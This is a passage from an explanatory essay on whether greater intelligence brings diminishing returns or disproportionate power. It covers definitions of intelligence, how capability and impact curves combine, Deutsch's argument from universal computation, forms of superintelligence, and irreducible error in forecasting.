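# Does more intelligence bring diminishing returns or disproportionate power?

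## What it means for intelligence to have diminishing returns

An input has diminishing returns when each additional unit adds less output than the one before. For example, the tenth sack of fertiliser on a field raises the harvest far less than the first. Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether intelligence has diminishing returns. Some think people are already near the point where being smarter stops helping much, so a far more intelligent machine would achieve only a little more than people do. Others think a modest gain in intelligence can greatly increase what an agent achieves, as it seems to have done for humans' ape ancestors.

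By 2026 both sides had to explain how AI systems could solve mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades while daily life stayed much the same. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that twenty years earlier even his most sceptical colleagues would have taken such results as a sign that it was time to panic. The economics writer Noah Smith (2026), in *What will more intelligence actually do for us?*, starts from one such result, an AI model's disproof of the 87-year-old Jacobian Conjecture, and points out that people still drive to work, scroll on their phones and collect a paycheck. Peter McCrory (2026), head of economics at the AI company Anthropic, observed in *Where Is the AI Jobs Apocalypse?* that AI had not raised unemployment either.

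Smith reports two explanations. The writer Ruxandra Teslo blames governance and other bottlenecks that slow the use of a new tool. François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine intelligence, conjectures that intelligence has an optimum and that smart humans are not very far from it. A quiet 2026 fits both explanations about equally well, so it is weak evidence for either. Their predictions differ only later, as the bottlenecks ease. The world should then change a lot if bottlenecks were the only cause, but less than one would expect from the mathematics if Chollet is right.

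### Intelligence, capability, impact and power

The most widely known formal definition comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They collected definitions from psychologists and computer scientists (more than 70, according to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026)) and boiled them down to one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned the sentence into a formula:

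$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, and $\mu$ is an environment, which means a task with a rule for rewarding the agent. The sum runs over the set $E$ of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the agent's expected total reward in $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes $\mu$, so each extra bit of complexity halves the environment's weight. Breadth matters most for the score. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because it can only play chess. Legg and Hutter argue that a crude program that just keeps a table of which actions led to rewards would score higher.

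Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objects to measuring intelligence by skill at tasks. He argues that with enough training data or built-in knowledge, engineers can give a system any level of skill, which hides how well it copes with anything new. A person who plays chess well must have learned the game, so their skill is good evidence that they can learn other things, but a chess program's skill is not. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much experience it has had.

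Legg and Hutter deliberately leave one kind of efficiency out of their definition. They write that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person because its brain was smaller. Their formula does reward learning quickly from experience, so their definition overlaps with Chollet's. The difference matters for the dispute about returns because, in Chollet's sense, a company could make its systems more capable for years by adding training data without making them more intelligent. A claim that intelligence in this sense is near its limit therefore doesn't imply any limit on what machines can do. Most participants in the dispute use the word more loosely, for the ability to learn and to reach goals across many kinds of task.

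Capability is what a system can do on specified tasks, such as proving theorems or repairing software. Impact is how the world changes when somebody uses a capability. Proving a famous conjecture takes great capability but may have almost no impact outside mathematics.

Power is the ability to bring about outcomes even when others resist, so it depends on what the others can do. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* (2026) that a single AI far better than all others at the military and security side of coding could destabilise relative power. The same ability would be much less of a problem if many firms sold it, although its impact on the world's software could be just as large. Power also doesn't require superiority at everything. In *Superintelligence is already here, today* (2026), Smith notes that humans conquered the planet even though chimpanzees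 have better short-term memories and rabbits are better at telling sounds apart.

### Three claims in one phrase

Somebody who says that intelligence has diminishing returns may mean that each additional unit of resources, such as a billion dollars or a gram of brain, adds less capability than the last. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, makes a claim of this kind in *Three Observations* (2025), where he writes that the intelligence of an AI model roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it.

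The phrase may also mean that further capability barely improves performance on the tasks people care about. Smith quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections, because the results depend too much on chance. On a task like that, AI could become more capable without forecasting much better.

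Diminishing returns may also mean that success has little impact. Hanson points out that a nation would not get rich by training its people mainly in mathematics and selling mathematical advice to the world, because total demand for such advice is quite low. For a similar reason, he doubts that large gains confined mostly to mathematics and coding would soon transform society. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan says his research on AI agents tries to measure the factors beyond capability that matter once people use a system.

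One can accept any of these claims and reject the others. Altman, for example, accepts that capability grows only with the logarithm of resources, but says that the social and economic value of each further step in intelligence grows faster than exponentially.

All three claims are about how able one system is, and the number of systems is a separate input. Smith argues that even if machines never get far beyond the best human minds, their owners can run more copies by building more data centres, while the number of human minds depends on the birth rate. A limit on individual intelligence would not by itself limit the total amount of thinking done.

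### How two curves combine

The capability curve shows how capability depends on resources, and the impact curve shows how impact depends on capability. The impact curve covers both success on tasks and the value of that success. Together, the two curves determine how impact depends on resources, and this combined curve can have a shape that neither has alone.

Suppose that capability $C$ grows with the logarithm of computing power $R$, so that $C = \log_{10} R$. Each tenfold rise in computing power then adds one unit of capability. This curve flattens badly. Starting from $R = 1$, the first unit of capability costs 9 additional units of computing power, the next costs 90, and the one after that 900. Now suppose that impact $I$ grows tenfold with each unit of capability, so that $I = 10^{C}$. Then

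$$I = 10^{\log_{10} R} = R$$

and impact is simply proportional to computing power. Twice the computers bring twice the effect, at every scale, even though the capability curve flattens the whole way.

More generally, if each unit of capability multiplies impact by $k$, then $I = k^{\log_{10} R} = R^{\log_{10} k}$. Overall returns diminish when $k$ is below ten and increase when it is above ten:

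| Computing power | Capability | Impact if k = 2 | Impact if k = 10 | Impact if k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| 100 | 2 | 4 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 8 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

So a logarithmic capability curve settles very little. The important quantity is $k$, and Altman in effect claims that $k$ rises as capability grows. He therefore sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon. He can cite scaling laws, which predict how models improve as their resources grow, as evidence for the logarithm. But he offers no data on the value of each further step, and his company depends on investors believing that $k$ rises, so this half of the argument is best read as a conjecture.

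The reverse combination is also possible. Capability could multiply by the same factor every year, on some natural measure, while impact grew only with the logarithm of capability. The world would then change by the same modest amount each year. This looks a good deal like 2026, though frictions could produce the same pattern.

### Intelligence has no natural unit

Computing power can be measured in operations and output in dollars, but intelligence has no comparable unit. An IQ score shows only where a person ranks in a population. Psychologists fit the scores to a bell curve with a mean of 100 and, in the United States, usually a standard deviation of 15. Chollet mocks the idea of an AI with an IQ of 10,000, which would be 660 standard deviations above the mean, a rank no population could contain. Because IQ is relative to a population, Legg and Hutter reject it for machines and look for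 an absolute measure.

The problem applies to any scale that only ranks minds, not just IQ. Anyone can stretch such a scale unevenly without changing the ranking, but doing so changes the shape of a curve plotted on it. On the Elo scale, which rates chess players by their results, a player who is 400 rating points ahead can expect to score ten points for every one the opponent scores. Imagine a program that starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 400 rating points every decade. The shape of its progress depends on the measure. Its rating rises in a straight line. The ratio of its score to the opponent's grows explosively, from 1 to 10, then 100, then 1,000. Its share of the points rises from 50% to 91%, then 99%, then 99.9%, which looks like diminishing returns.

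Legg and Hutter's formula has the same problem, even though it is absolute. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer could run. Because scores are bounded, progress on this scale must flatten eventually, whatever happens in the world. The formula also gives less weight to more complex environments. One that takes 20 more bits to describe counts for about a millionth as much, so an enormous improvement at any single complicated task, such as running a drug company, would barely move the score. The weights depend on which universal computer is used to measure program length. Legg and Hutter concede that a different choice can change the relative intelligence of two agents, though they expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines.

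Changing the scale used for capability does not change the overall relation between computing power and impact. In the example with computing power, replacing the capability scale $C$ with $C' = 10^{C}$ turns both curves into straight lines, $C' = R$ for capability and $I = C'$ for impact. The original curves were flat and steep only because of the scale chosen for capability. The claim that intelligence has diminishing returns is therefore true or false only when both axes have a stated measure. For example, it could relate computing power in operations to the length of task that a system can complete, or length of task to dollars of output.

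### The smooth-curve argument

Many people who expect no abrupt change reason from the shape of past trends. Scott Alexander, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, reports the version of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Whoever can build an impressive thing today could probably have built a slightly less impressive one a little earlier, and that one would still have been pretty impressive. So few transformative things should arrive without precursors. Alexander adds the history of British GDP, which runs as a smooth exponential straight through the Industrial Revolution. In steps, the argument is:

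1. Capability has grown smoothly, and will go on doing so.
2. Impact follows capability.
3. So impact will grow smoothly.

Smooth growth can still be fast. World GDP currently doubles about every 25 years, and Christiano expects it to double over some four-year period before it ever doubles in a single year.

Premise 1 has decent historical support. The research group AI Impacts looked for jumps in technological trends. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) found no jump in the ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018 that equaled more than ten years of earlier progress.

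Premise 2 is the disputed one. Almost everybody accepts that more capability tends to bring more impact, but the conclusion needs the stronger claim that small steps in capability never bring very large steps in impact. A threshold would be a counterexample. McCrory notes that there is no job in which AI systematically handles every task. Suppose that employers could replace a worker only once software covered the whole job. Coverage could then rise from 10% to 99% without anyone being replaced, and the last percentage point would make replacement possible. Critics of the premise can also cite human ancestors. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* describes that argument as one for a jump "in returns, if not in intelligence itself".

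Defenders of premise 2 can reply that different jobs would cross their thresholds at different times, and that many small jumps add up to a smooth total. AI that can do only part of a job also helps workers long before it could replace them. This reply seems right for an economy of many separate jobs, but it is less convincing where one threshold affects nearly everything at once. Narayanan, who generally expects gradual change, makes an exception for a future discontinuity such as self-improving AI.

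### Steep is not the same as sudden

A steep impact curve brings a lot of impact per unit of capability. How sudden the change is depends on the calendar as well, because the yearly change in impact is the steepness of the impact curve multiplied by the speed at which capability rises:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{dI}{dC} \cdot \frac{dC}{dt}$$

Suppose each unit of capability multiplies impact by ten. If developers take fifty years to gain each unit, impact grows by less than 5% a year. If they gain one every year, impact grows tenfold every year.

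Even the tenfold case need not involve a discontinuity, which AI Impacts defines as abrupt progress far above what the earlier trend would predict. It measures the size of a discontinuity by how many years early the progress came. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and an invention now takes it to 800. That is 100 years of progress in 5, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it is at least 10 years, large if it is at least 100, and robust if the old trend was clear enough that the new point plainly breaks from it. A steady tenfold rise each year, once established, contains no discontinuity, because every point is what the trend would predict.

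Whether progress appears to jump depends heavily on the measure. Nuclear weapons brought about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate in energy released per weight of explosive, but AI Impacts found no clear progress in the cost of a given explosive force. It also depends on how the earlier trend is extended. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships shows eleven jumps of between 10 and 100 years from 1637 to 1876 if the trend is assumed to be linear or exponential, but none of more than ten years if it is fitted with a hyperbola, a curve that speeds up faster than any exponential.

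AI Impacts examined 38 trends, which it picked because they looked likely to contain jumps, and found ten events that produced a large and robust one. Among measures of a single product feature, such as the size of ships, 11 of 16 had at least one large jump. Among measures closer to what the product is for, none of 6 did. The numbers are small and the sample is far from random, but they lend some support to premise 2, because a jump in one feature often seems to bring a smaller improvement in how well the product serves its purpose.

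## The argument that all universal computers are equivalent

Some people who doubt that machines could be vastly more intelligent than humans rely on a 1930s result about computers. Any computer of a certain basic kind can, with enough time and memory, compute whatever any other computer can. Human brains seem to be computers of this kind. If so, no machine could have thoughts permanently beyond people. Almost everyone accepts the result, but people disagree about what it implies for intelligence.

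### Turing machines and universality

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing wanted to define precisely what it means to calculate something by following fixed rules. He pictured a clerk working with pencil and paper and reduced the clerk's work to its simplest parts. The result was an imaginary device now called a Turing machine. It has a long tape of squares, each blank or holding one symbol, and a head that sits over one square at a time. The machine is always in one of a finite number of internal states. Given the current state and the symbol under the head, a finite table of rules determines what the machine writes, which way the head moves and which state the machine enters next.

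A machine that adds one to a binary number needs only two rules. It starts on the rightmost digit. If the digit is 1, it writes 0 and moves one square left. If the digit is 0, or the square is blank, it writes 1 and stops. Starting from 1011 (eleven), it turns the last two digits into 0 and the next one into 1, which leaves 1100 (twelve).

An ordinary Turing machine follows one fixed table of rules and so does one job, but Turing showed that a single machine could do the job of every other one. Its tape holds the other machine's rules as data, followed by that machine's input, and it looks up the rules and carries them out one by one. For the same reason, a laptop can run both a spreadsheet and a chess program. A system that can imitate every other machine in this way is called universal, or Turing-complete. Even very simple systems can be universal. In the Game of Life, squares on a grid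 switch on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on, and those rules are enough for universality if the grid is unlimited. Universality by itself is therefore a poor sign of intelligence.

According to the Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine can compute every function that a person could compute by a fixed step-by-step method. Nobody can prove this, because "a fixed step-by-step method" is an informal idea. The main evidence is that the logician Alonzo Church, Turing and others defined the idea in quite different ways and all arrived at the same set of functions. Quantum computers can't compute any functions outside this set, though they should solve some problems much faster.

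There are functions that no universal computer can compute. Turing proved that no machine, however powerful, can work out for every program and input whether the program will eventually stop.

The argument ignores limits on time and memory. A Turing machine's tape never runs out, and a function counts as computable even if computing it takes a trillion years.

### From universal machines to a human maximum

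In its full form, the argument about intelligence goes as follows:

1. All universal computers can compute the same functions.
2. A person with a pen and enough paper is a universal computer.
3. Thinking is a kind of computation.
4. So no mind can think anything that a human cannot.
5. So humans are at or near the maximum of intelligence.

The best-known defender of this argument is David Deutsch, a physicist who founded the field of quantum computation. Some people worry that artificial general intelligences (AGIs), machines that could think as people do, might become so good at thinking that humans would be like insects to them. Deutsch (2019) answers in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* that all thinking is computation and any universal computer can emulate any other, so human brains can think anything that an AGI can, apart from limits of speed and memory, "both of which can be equalized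 by technology".

Deutsch reserves the word "thinking" for processes that create explanations, and he doesn't believe that a system can think just because it is Turing-complete. He says that computer programs so far "have no idea what they are doing or why". He calls people universal explainers. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, an admiring essay in the newsletter Fallible Pieces, derives the idea that people are universal explainers from the Church–Turing thesis. But the thesis can't be enough, since a laptop is as universal as any computer and, by Deutsch's account, explains nothing.

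So he needs a further argument about explanations. He gave one in *David Deutsch* (2022), when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why AIs would be no more fundamentally intelligent than humans. Deutsch argued against the astronomer Martin Rees, who thinks that extraterrestrials might understand things that people never could, just as people understand quantum mechanics and apes do not. On this view, extra computing hardware would not help people, because the aliens' brains would have special parts for those concepts. Deutsch replied that any such part would itself be a computer. If a brain region supplies mathematical insight, or the ability to love, it does so by exchanging electrical and chemical signals with the rest of the brain. An artificial device that sent the same signals would do the same job, and a person who lacked the region could add the device. He concluded that humans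 and AGIs have the same range.

He also asks anyone who says something is beyond human understanding to explain why. He accepts that almost all mathematical propositions are undecidable, because there is a worked-out argument for it, but he sees no comparable argument about understanding the physical world. He believes that all interesting problems are soluble, but admits that this is a philosophical theory, which no experiment could prove wrong.

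Deutsch does not say that humans are near the maximum of intelligence. He told Patel that human horizons are unlimited, though nothing guarantees that people will make progress. He also treats differences in speed as real. People would need longer than the age of the universe to solve some versions of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities. His account of prehistory in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* also counts against a human maximum. He argues that early people were fully capable of creative thought but their cultures suppressed it, so hundreds of thousands of years passed with almost no innovation. On this account, minds with the same range can differ enormously in speed, memory and knowledge, and so in what they achieve.

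A version of the argument that circulates on internet forums comes closer to claiming that human intelligence is the maximum. Its proponents say that somewhere between honeybees and humans, minds changed in kind and became able to learn anything that anyone could learn. They argue that no mind can be more than universal, so this was the last change in kind. A superintelligence would then be like a very smart person with a faster brain and a larger working memory. One objection is that an ant's brain may be Turing-complete too. Proponents answer that nobody can teach an ant to operate a universal computer, whereas people can learn to operate one and invented the idea.

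This answer separates humans from ants, but there is little evidence that nothing lies above humans. Proponents say they can't think of anything a motivated person with enough time would be unable to grasp, but people would be badly placed to think of such a thing if it existed. It is also unclear where the change of kind happened. Plenty of people never learn quantum mechanics despite years of schooling. If the boundary is blurred enough to run through the human population, minds further past it than any human may be possible.

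Even if there is a sharp boundary, humans may be only just past it. Programmers call a language a "Turing tarpit" if every possible program can be written in it but anything interesting is very hard to write. Abstract thought may be like this for humans, possible but hard. Most students take years to learn quantum mechanics, while toddlers learn to speak without lessons. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, as quoted on organism.earth, suggests that we are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". He thinks humans filled that niche because they got there first. If he is right, one can accept all the claims about universality and still expect minds much more intelligent than ours to be possible.

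### A finite person with a pen

Deutsch treats thought as computation because a brain is a physical object, and a universal computer can simulate any physical process given enough time and memory. He concedes that nobody can prove a brain simulation possible without building one or having a design that provably works. Some people reject the premise. The physicist Roger Penrose, for example, argues that human mathematical insight goes beyond anything a computer could do. If Penrose were right, the argument would fail, but only because people could do something computers can't. Most of those who expect machines to overtake humans accept that thinking is computation, so they need a different objection to the argument.

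Computer scientists call a real machine universal if it would be universal with unlimited memory, and by that convention a person with a pen qualifies. Under a stricter standard, no person would qualify, because brains have finite memory and people die, and no laptop would either. *Superintelligence 5* (2014), Katja Grace's notes and discussion for an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, cites a note in which Bostrom grants that humans can solve every computable problem by running a Turing machine by hand.

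An example shows how slow this would be. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. For each token it performs roughly two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for every active parameter, meaning every stored number that it uses for that token. A model with 100 billion active parameters therefore needs about 200 billion operations per token. Suppose somebody does them by hand at one per second, without sleeping:

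$$\frac{2 \times 10^{11} \text{ seconds}}{3.16 \times 10^{7} \text{ seconds per year}} \approx 6{,}300 \text{ years}$$

Someone who started about a thousand years before writing was invented would be finishing the first token about now. An answer of 500 tokens would take more than three million years. The parameters alone, at a hundred to a page, would fill a billion pages. A computer with modern AI chips performs the same operations in a fraction of a second.

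The person would also make mistakes. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 5*, one participant objected that humans are too inaccurate to simulate a Turing machine. Another replied that even somebody who got 5% of the steps wrong could arrange the work so that the errors didn't spoil the result. The reply is correct, but guarding against errors takes time. The simplest method is to repeat each operation and keep the majority answer. If the mistakes are independent, doing every operation 31 times gives a better than 95% chance of getting all 200 billion right, and one token then takes almost 200,000 years.

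So a person can compute what the model computes only if we ignore lifespans. This difference in speed matters, even though computer scientists usually ignore constant factors. They classify a method by how the number of steps grows as the problem gets larger, and treat two machines as equivalent even if one performs every step a million times faster. Gwern Branwen points out in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that humans and AIs could face the same growth in difficulty and still perform very differently.

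How much a constant factor matters depends on the problem. Suppose a machine is a million times faster than a person. If the number of steps grows with the square of the problem's size, the machine can handle problems a thousand times as large in the same time. If the number of steps doubles with each additional item, it can handle only about 20 more items. For many problems of practical importance, including the travelling salesman problem, every known method that always finds the exact answer slows down about this sharply, so even a much faster machine can solve only slightly larger problems. But when the number of steps grows more slowly, a difference in speed that the theory leaves out can mean that a job takes an afternoon instead of more than a lifetime.

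### Carrying out steps without understanding them

Even if time were no obstacle, it wouldn't follow that a person could understand whatever a machine understands. Branwen imagines an ant with galaxies of notebooks and billions of years to fill them. Perhaps it could eventually work out how to understand human civilisation, but that understanding would be in the notebooks, not in the ant. He also asks how anyone would get the ant to make good use of the notebooks.

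The person who computes a language model by hand is in much the same position as the ant. After 6,300 years of arithmetic they have one token, possibly from a language they can't read, and no idea why the model produced it. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook without knowing any Chinese. Searle concluded that computers don't understand anything. Many philosophers reply that the whole system of man, rules and paper might understand Chinese, but hardly any of them think the man does.

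The claim that no mind can think anything a human cannot is ambiguous. The theory of computation supports the claim that a person could carry out the steps of any machine's thinking, but not that the person could grasp the thought. Someone who works through the steps by hand is only doing the work of the machine's processor.

Deutsch has a better defence than this. He thinks that people could learn the explanation without doing the calculations by hand. A good explanation is usually far shorter than the calculations behind it, and somebody can understand why a bridge stands up without repeating the engineer's sums. This has worked very well in science so far. But no theorem guarantees that every truth worth knowing has an explanation short enough to fit in a human brain, or even to learn in a lifetime. Where none exists, people would need larger brains or the help of machines.

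A universal computer can run any program that would solve a problem, but someone also has to find that program, and much of what people ordinarily mean by intelligence lies in finding it. One participant in *Superintelligence 5* imagined giving a monkey an extremely fast universal computer. The monkey would know what it wanted, such as unlimited bananas, but would have no idea how to use the computer to get them. The participant thought that he would have a better chance, but that his ability to come up with the right program would still limit him.

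### Deutsch and Patel on differences among people

Anyone who claims that all people are universal explainers has to account for how much people differ. Patel asked Deutsch whether the village idiot could create the theory of quantum computing if he wanted to. Patel said that 21 to 24% of American adults fall in the lowest level of a national literacy survey and cannot do basic tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence. If such people can't explain quantum computing, he asked, doesn't the theory of universal explainers fail?

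Deutsch allowed that severe brain defects can limit what somebody can learn. But if the group is as large as 24% of the population, he said, the cause is definitely software, meaning the ideas and interests in a mind. He compared it to learning Mandarin. His friend Brett Hall would like to speak it but will never want to enough to do the work, although nothing about his brain prevents him. Some of Deutsch's relatives never wanted to learn foreign languages, yet they learned them quickly once they had to emigrate. In a culture where good jobs required Mandarin, Hall would end up in low-level work, and people might wrongly blame his brain.

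Patel found it mysterious that people would choose the same lower pay and worse test scores that they would get if they were less able. He also pointed out that identical twins who grow up apart have similar IQ scores. Deutsch suggested that adoptive parents might respond, without realising it, to some trait that researchers have never measured. That is possible, but Deutsch could not name the trait, and the same kind of defence would work against almost any evidence. Patel had already rejected the theory in a January 2022 essay, arguing that it can't explain why some animals are smart and some humans are stupid.

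In the interview, Patel brought up a cat that works out, without seeing another cat do it, that jumping on a door handle will open the door. This seemed to him like a small amount of creativity, which would mean that creativity comes in degrees. Deutsch attributed the behavior to a very sophisticated inherited program. Deutsch thinks the program lets animals cope with new situations but not create explanations.

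Even if Deutsch is right about this, people still differ greatly in what they achieve. Somebody who will never do the work of learning quantum computing will not contribute to it, whatever they could do in principle. Deutsch told Patel that an ape's brain could probably hold a human mind if somebody could make intricate enough changes to its neurons. So on his view, differences in software are enough to separate apes from people, and two minds with equal hardware could still achieve very different amounts.

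Deutsch argues that people can use tools to make up the remaining differences, in speed and memory. If somebody builds a computer that can think faster than a brain, he says, people can use the same technology to make their own thinking just as fast. He therefore calls it a fallacy to worry that AGIs are uniquely dangerous because they could run on ever better hardware. People have used technology to help them think since they invented writing and tallying. Patel disagreed that anyone could expand a brain's speed and memory so easily, but put the point aside to talk about software.

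The reply that people can keep up by adding hardware implies that speed and memory matter, and that people as they are now aren't near the maximum. It also assumes that suitable hardware for brains will arrive about as early as the machines it is supposed to match, at a price people can pay. The theory of computation gives no reason to expect that. A fast AGI could exist for decades before anyone worked out how to speed up a human brain, and until then the two would be equal only in principle.

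Ordinary tools are a poor substitute, because they speed up only part of a person's thinking. If a share $p$ of a job can go to a tool that is $s$ times faster than the person, the whole job gets faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1 - p) + p/s}$$

If a scientist can hand over 90% of her thinking to a tool, even an infinitely fast tool makes her only ten times faster, because the other 10% takes as long as before. A machine that does all of the thinking itself has no such limit. To match it, the scientist would have to speed up her own mind. That would make her partly artificial, so her abilities would be little evidence of what humans can do today.

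### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom's book describes three ways a mind could be superintelligent, and the argument from universal computers bears on at most one of them. *Superintelligence 5* summarizes a speed superintelligence as one that does what a human does, only faster. At a million times human speed, it would get through a century of thought in 53 minutes. It could have exactly the same range as a human, so a proof that their ranges are equal is no objection to it. Bostrom notes that digital components can run about ten million times faster than neurons. A digital mind might need a great many operations to do the work of one neuron, so it wouldn't necessarily think ten million times faster, but the difference suggests that human speed isn't close to a physical limit.

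A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that work together, and it does best at tasks that divide into parts. Leo and Pablo add in *Collective superintelligence*, an Effective Altruism Forum entry, that its overall performance must vastly exceed that of any current cognitive system, so an ordinary company or university wouldn't count. Numbers alone can make a group much faster. If eight billion people could each do one operation per second and share the results instantly, they would compute a token of the language model in 25 seconds instead of the 6,300 years one person would need, though nobody would have gained the ability to think a new kind of thought.

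A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans can't do in practice, even if it is no faster than they are. Bostrom compares the gap to the one between humans and other animals. Deutsch's argument seems to exclude this form of superintelligence, but the definition is about what humans can't do in practice, and a task that a person could complete in three million years can still be impossible for them in practice.

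Since Bostrom grants that humans could run a Turing machine by hand, the reading group asked whether a quality superintelligence is anything more than a very fast human. One participant thought it was different because making a system 10% faster speeds up every task by the same modest amount, whereas a better method can suddenly turn particular tasks from hopeless to easy. His example was the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A new method might make it practical to get within 15% of the best division.

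Another participant replied that the distinction is blurry, because a better method is often one that needs fewer steps. For example, sorting a list of a million items by comparing every item with every other takes about a trillion steps, whereas a good sorting method takes about 20 million. The second method is about 50,000 times faster, which could look like a different kind of ability to somebody waiting for the answer. *Superintelligence 5* also reports Bostrom's view that each form of superintelligence could eventually create the others, so a machine that was merely fast could use its extra time to design a better mind.

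The argument therefore excludes only a quality superintelligence whose thoughts no human could reproduce even with unlimited time, paper and accuracy. Neither an AI nor a person could decide for every program whether it will stop. If an AI proves a theorem, a person could in principle check each of the finite steps in the proof, although a long enough proof would take longer than a lifetime to check. But minds compete with limited time and memory, and the equivalence of universal computers is compatible both with a capability curve that flattens just above the human level and with one that keeps rising far beyond it.

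## Tasks on which nobody can do much better than people

The nature of the problems might also limit what intelligence can achieve. Nobody, however clever, can call a fair coin correctly more than half the time in the long run. If many important tasks are like this, and people already do them about as well as anyone could, then machines far more intelligent than people would achieve little more. On this view, machines could have thoughts no person will ever have, which the argument from universal computers rules out, but those thoughts wouldn't help much.

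### Chollet's rounder ball

Chollet made a very general version of this argument in a series of posts in March 2026, which Smith quotes in his newsletter, Noahpinion. Chollet calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", and thinks people wrongly picture it as something like height, which could grow without limit. He compares making a mind more intelligent to making a ball rounder rather than making a tower taller. At some point the ball is so close to spherical that any improvement is marginal.

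The ratio comes from his definition of intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills. Efficiencies usually have a maximum. An electric motor that turns 95% of its electricity into motion can't become twice as efficient, though somebody could build a bigger motor or run a thousand of them. Learning has a similar limit, because a set of examples contains only so much information. If two rules fit every example equally well, even an ideal learner can't be sure which one is right.

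So it's plausible that a bound exists. Chollet's argument also requires people to be close to it, but he gives no measurement of this in his posts. He says only that smart individuals haven't quite reached it yet. He accepts that machines will have other advantages, such as faster processing and perfect recall, but says people can get most of these from external tools.

Alex Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, accepts that people learn very efficiently from few examples, but points out that a learner can be optimal only for a particular set of problems. He relies on the "no free lunch" theorem, that no learning method does better than any other when averaged over every conceivable problem, so a method that gains on some problems must lose on others. Towell infers that human minds, which evolved to handle things like small social groups, must be poor at problems of other kinds.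 This inference goes too far, because most conceivable problems are pure noise that nobody will ever face, and a mind could still be close to the best on every problem that comes up. But the theorem does mean that Chollet has to say which problems he has in mind.

Towell also doubts that tools can make up for a small working memory. People can keep about seven items in mind. A notebook can store 500 variables, but its owner still has to relate them about seven at a time. Suppose 500 switches flip at random, and an alarm sounds whenever an odd number of them are on. Anyone who knows this rule can check it with a pencil. But someone who doesn't could study groups of seven switches forever without finding any connection to the alarm, because knowing the state of any seven, or even of 499, doesn't help predict whether the total is odd. Such tools seem to help people much more with checking patterns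 than with discovering them.

Towell's own example is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein, which depends on how thousands of its parts affect one another all at once. Researchers with supercomputers had worked on the problem for decades. Chollet could reply that AlphaFold is itself a tool that people built. But if every AI counts as a human tool, then by definition no machine can overtake people who use tools. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, makes this objection to their view that AI is in no useful sense more intelligent than people using AI, because any improvement in the AI then counts for the human side too.

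Smith had suggested a similar idea a year before Chollet. He noted that Terence Tao, perhaps the greatest living mathematician, sounds superhuman when discussing mathematics but like a fairly smart normal person when discussing where to get lunch, and he wondered whether people were already near the maximum at judgements like that. It's hard to say what would count as evidence, because nobody has a standard for a perfect choice of lunch, so a much better adviser and a slightly better one might look the same.

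Smith also describes a way Chollet could be wrong. Some patterns might be too complicated for a person to grasp or explain to a colleague, but still regular enough for a machine to use. Smith calls them "cloud laws". Researchers spent decades looking for simple principles behind human language with little success, and then language models learned to write like people without anyone fully understanding how. If parts of economics or plasma physics are like this, groups of people with notebooks and ordinary computers couldn't match AI there, because they would have to explain every pattern to each other in words.

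### The error that nobody can remove

Narayanan and Kapoor had made a narrower claim in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They accept that machines far outperform people at chess, which rewards fast calculation, but expect few real-world tasks to be like it. They write that many other tasks have a high "irreducible error", which nobody can avoid because the outcome is partly random, and that people already perform close to that limit.

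A standard way to score forecasts shows what they mean. The Brier score of a forecast is the square of the difference between the probability somebody gave and what happened, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If an event has a true probability $p$ and somebody forecasts $q$, the expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The forecaster controls only the last term. If an event has a true probability of 0.7, a perfect forecaster says 0.7 and still expects a score of 0.21, because the event fails to happen 30% of the time. Someone who says 0.6 expects 0.22, and someone who knows nothing and says 0.5 expects 0.25. The perfect forecaster's expected score is therefore only 0.04 better than the ignorant one's, and the person who says 0.6 gets three quarters of that improvement.

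Such small differences are also hard to detect. With events like this one, it takes more than 300 independent questions for the perfect forecaster's average lead over the person who says 0.6 to reach twice its typical chance variation. But the difference can still matter. If a betting market sells 60-cent tickets that pay a dollar when the event happens, someone who knows that the chance is 70% makes an average profit of 17% on each ticket.

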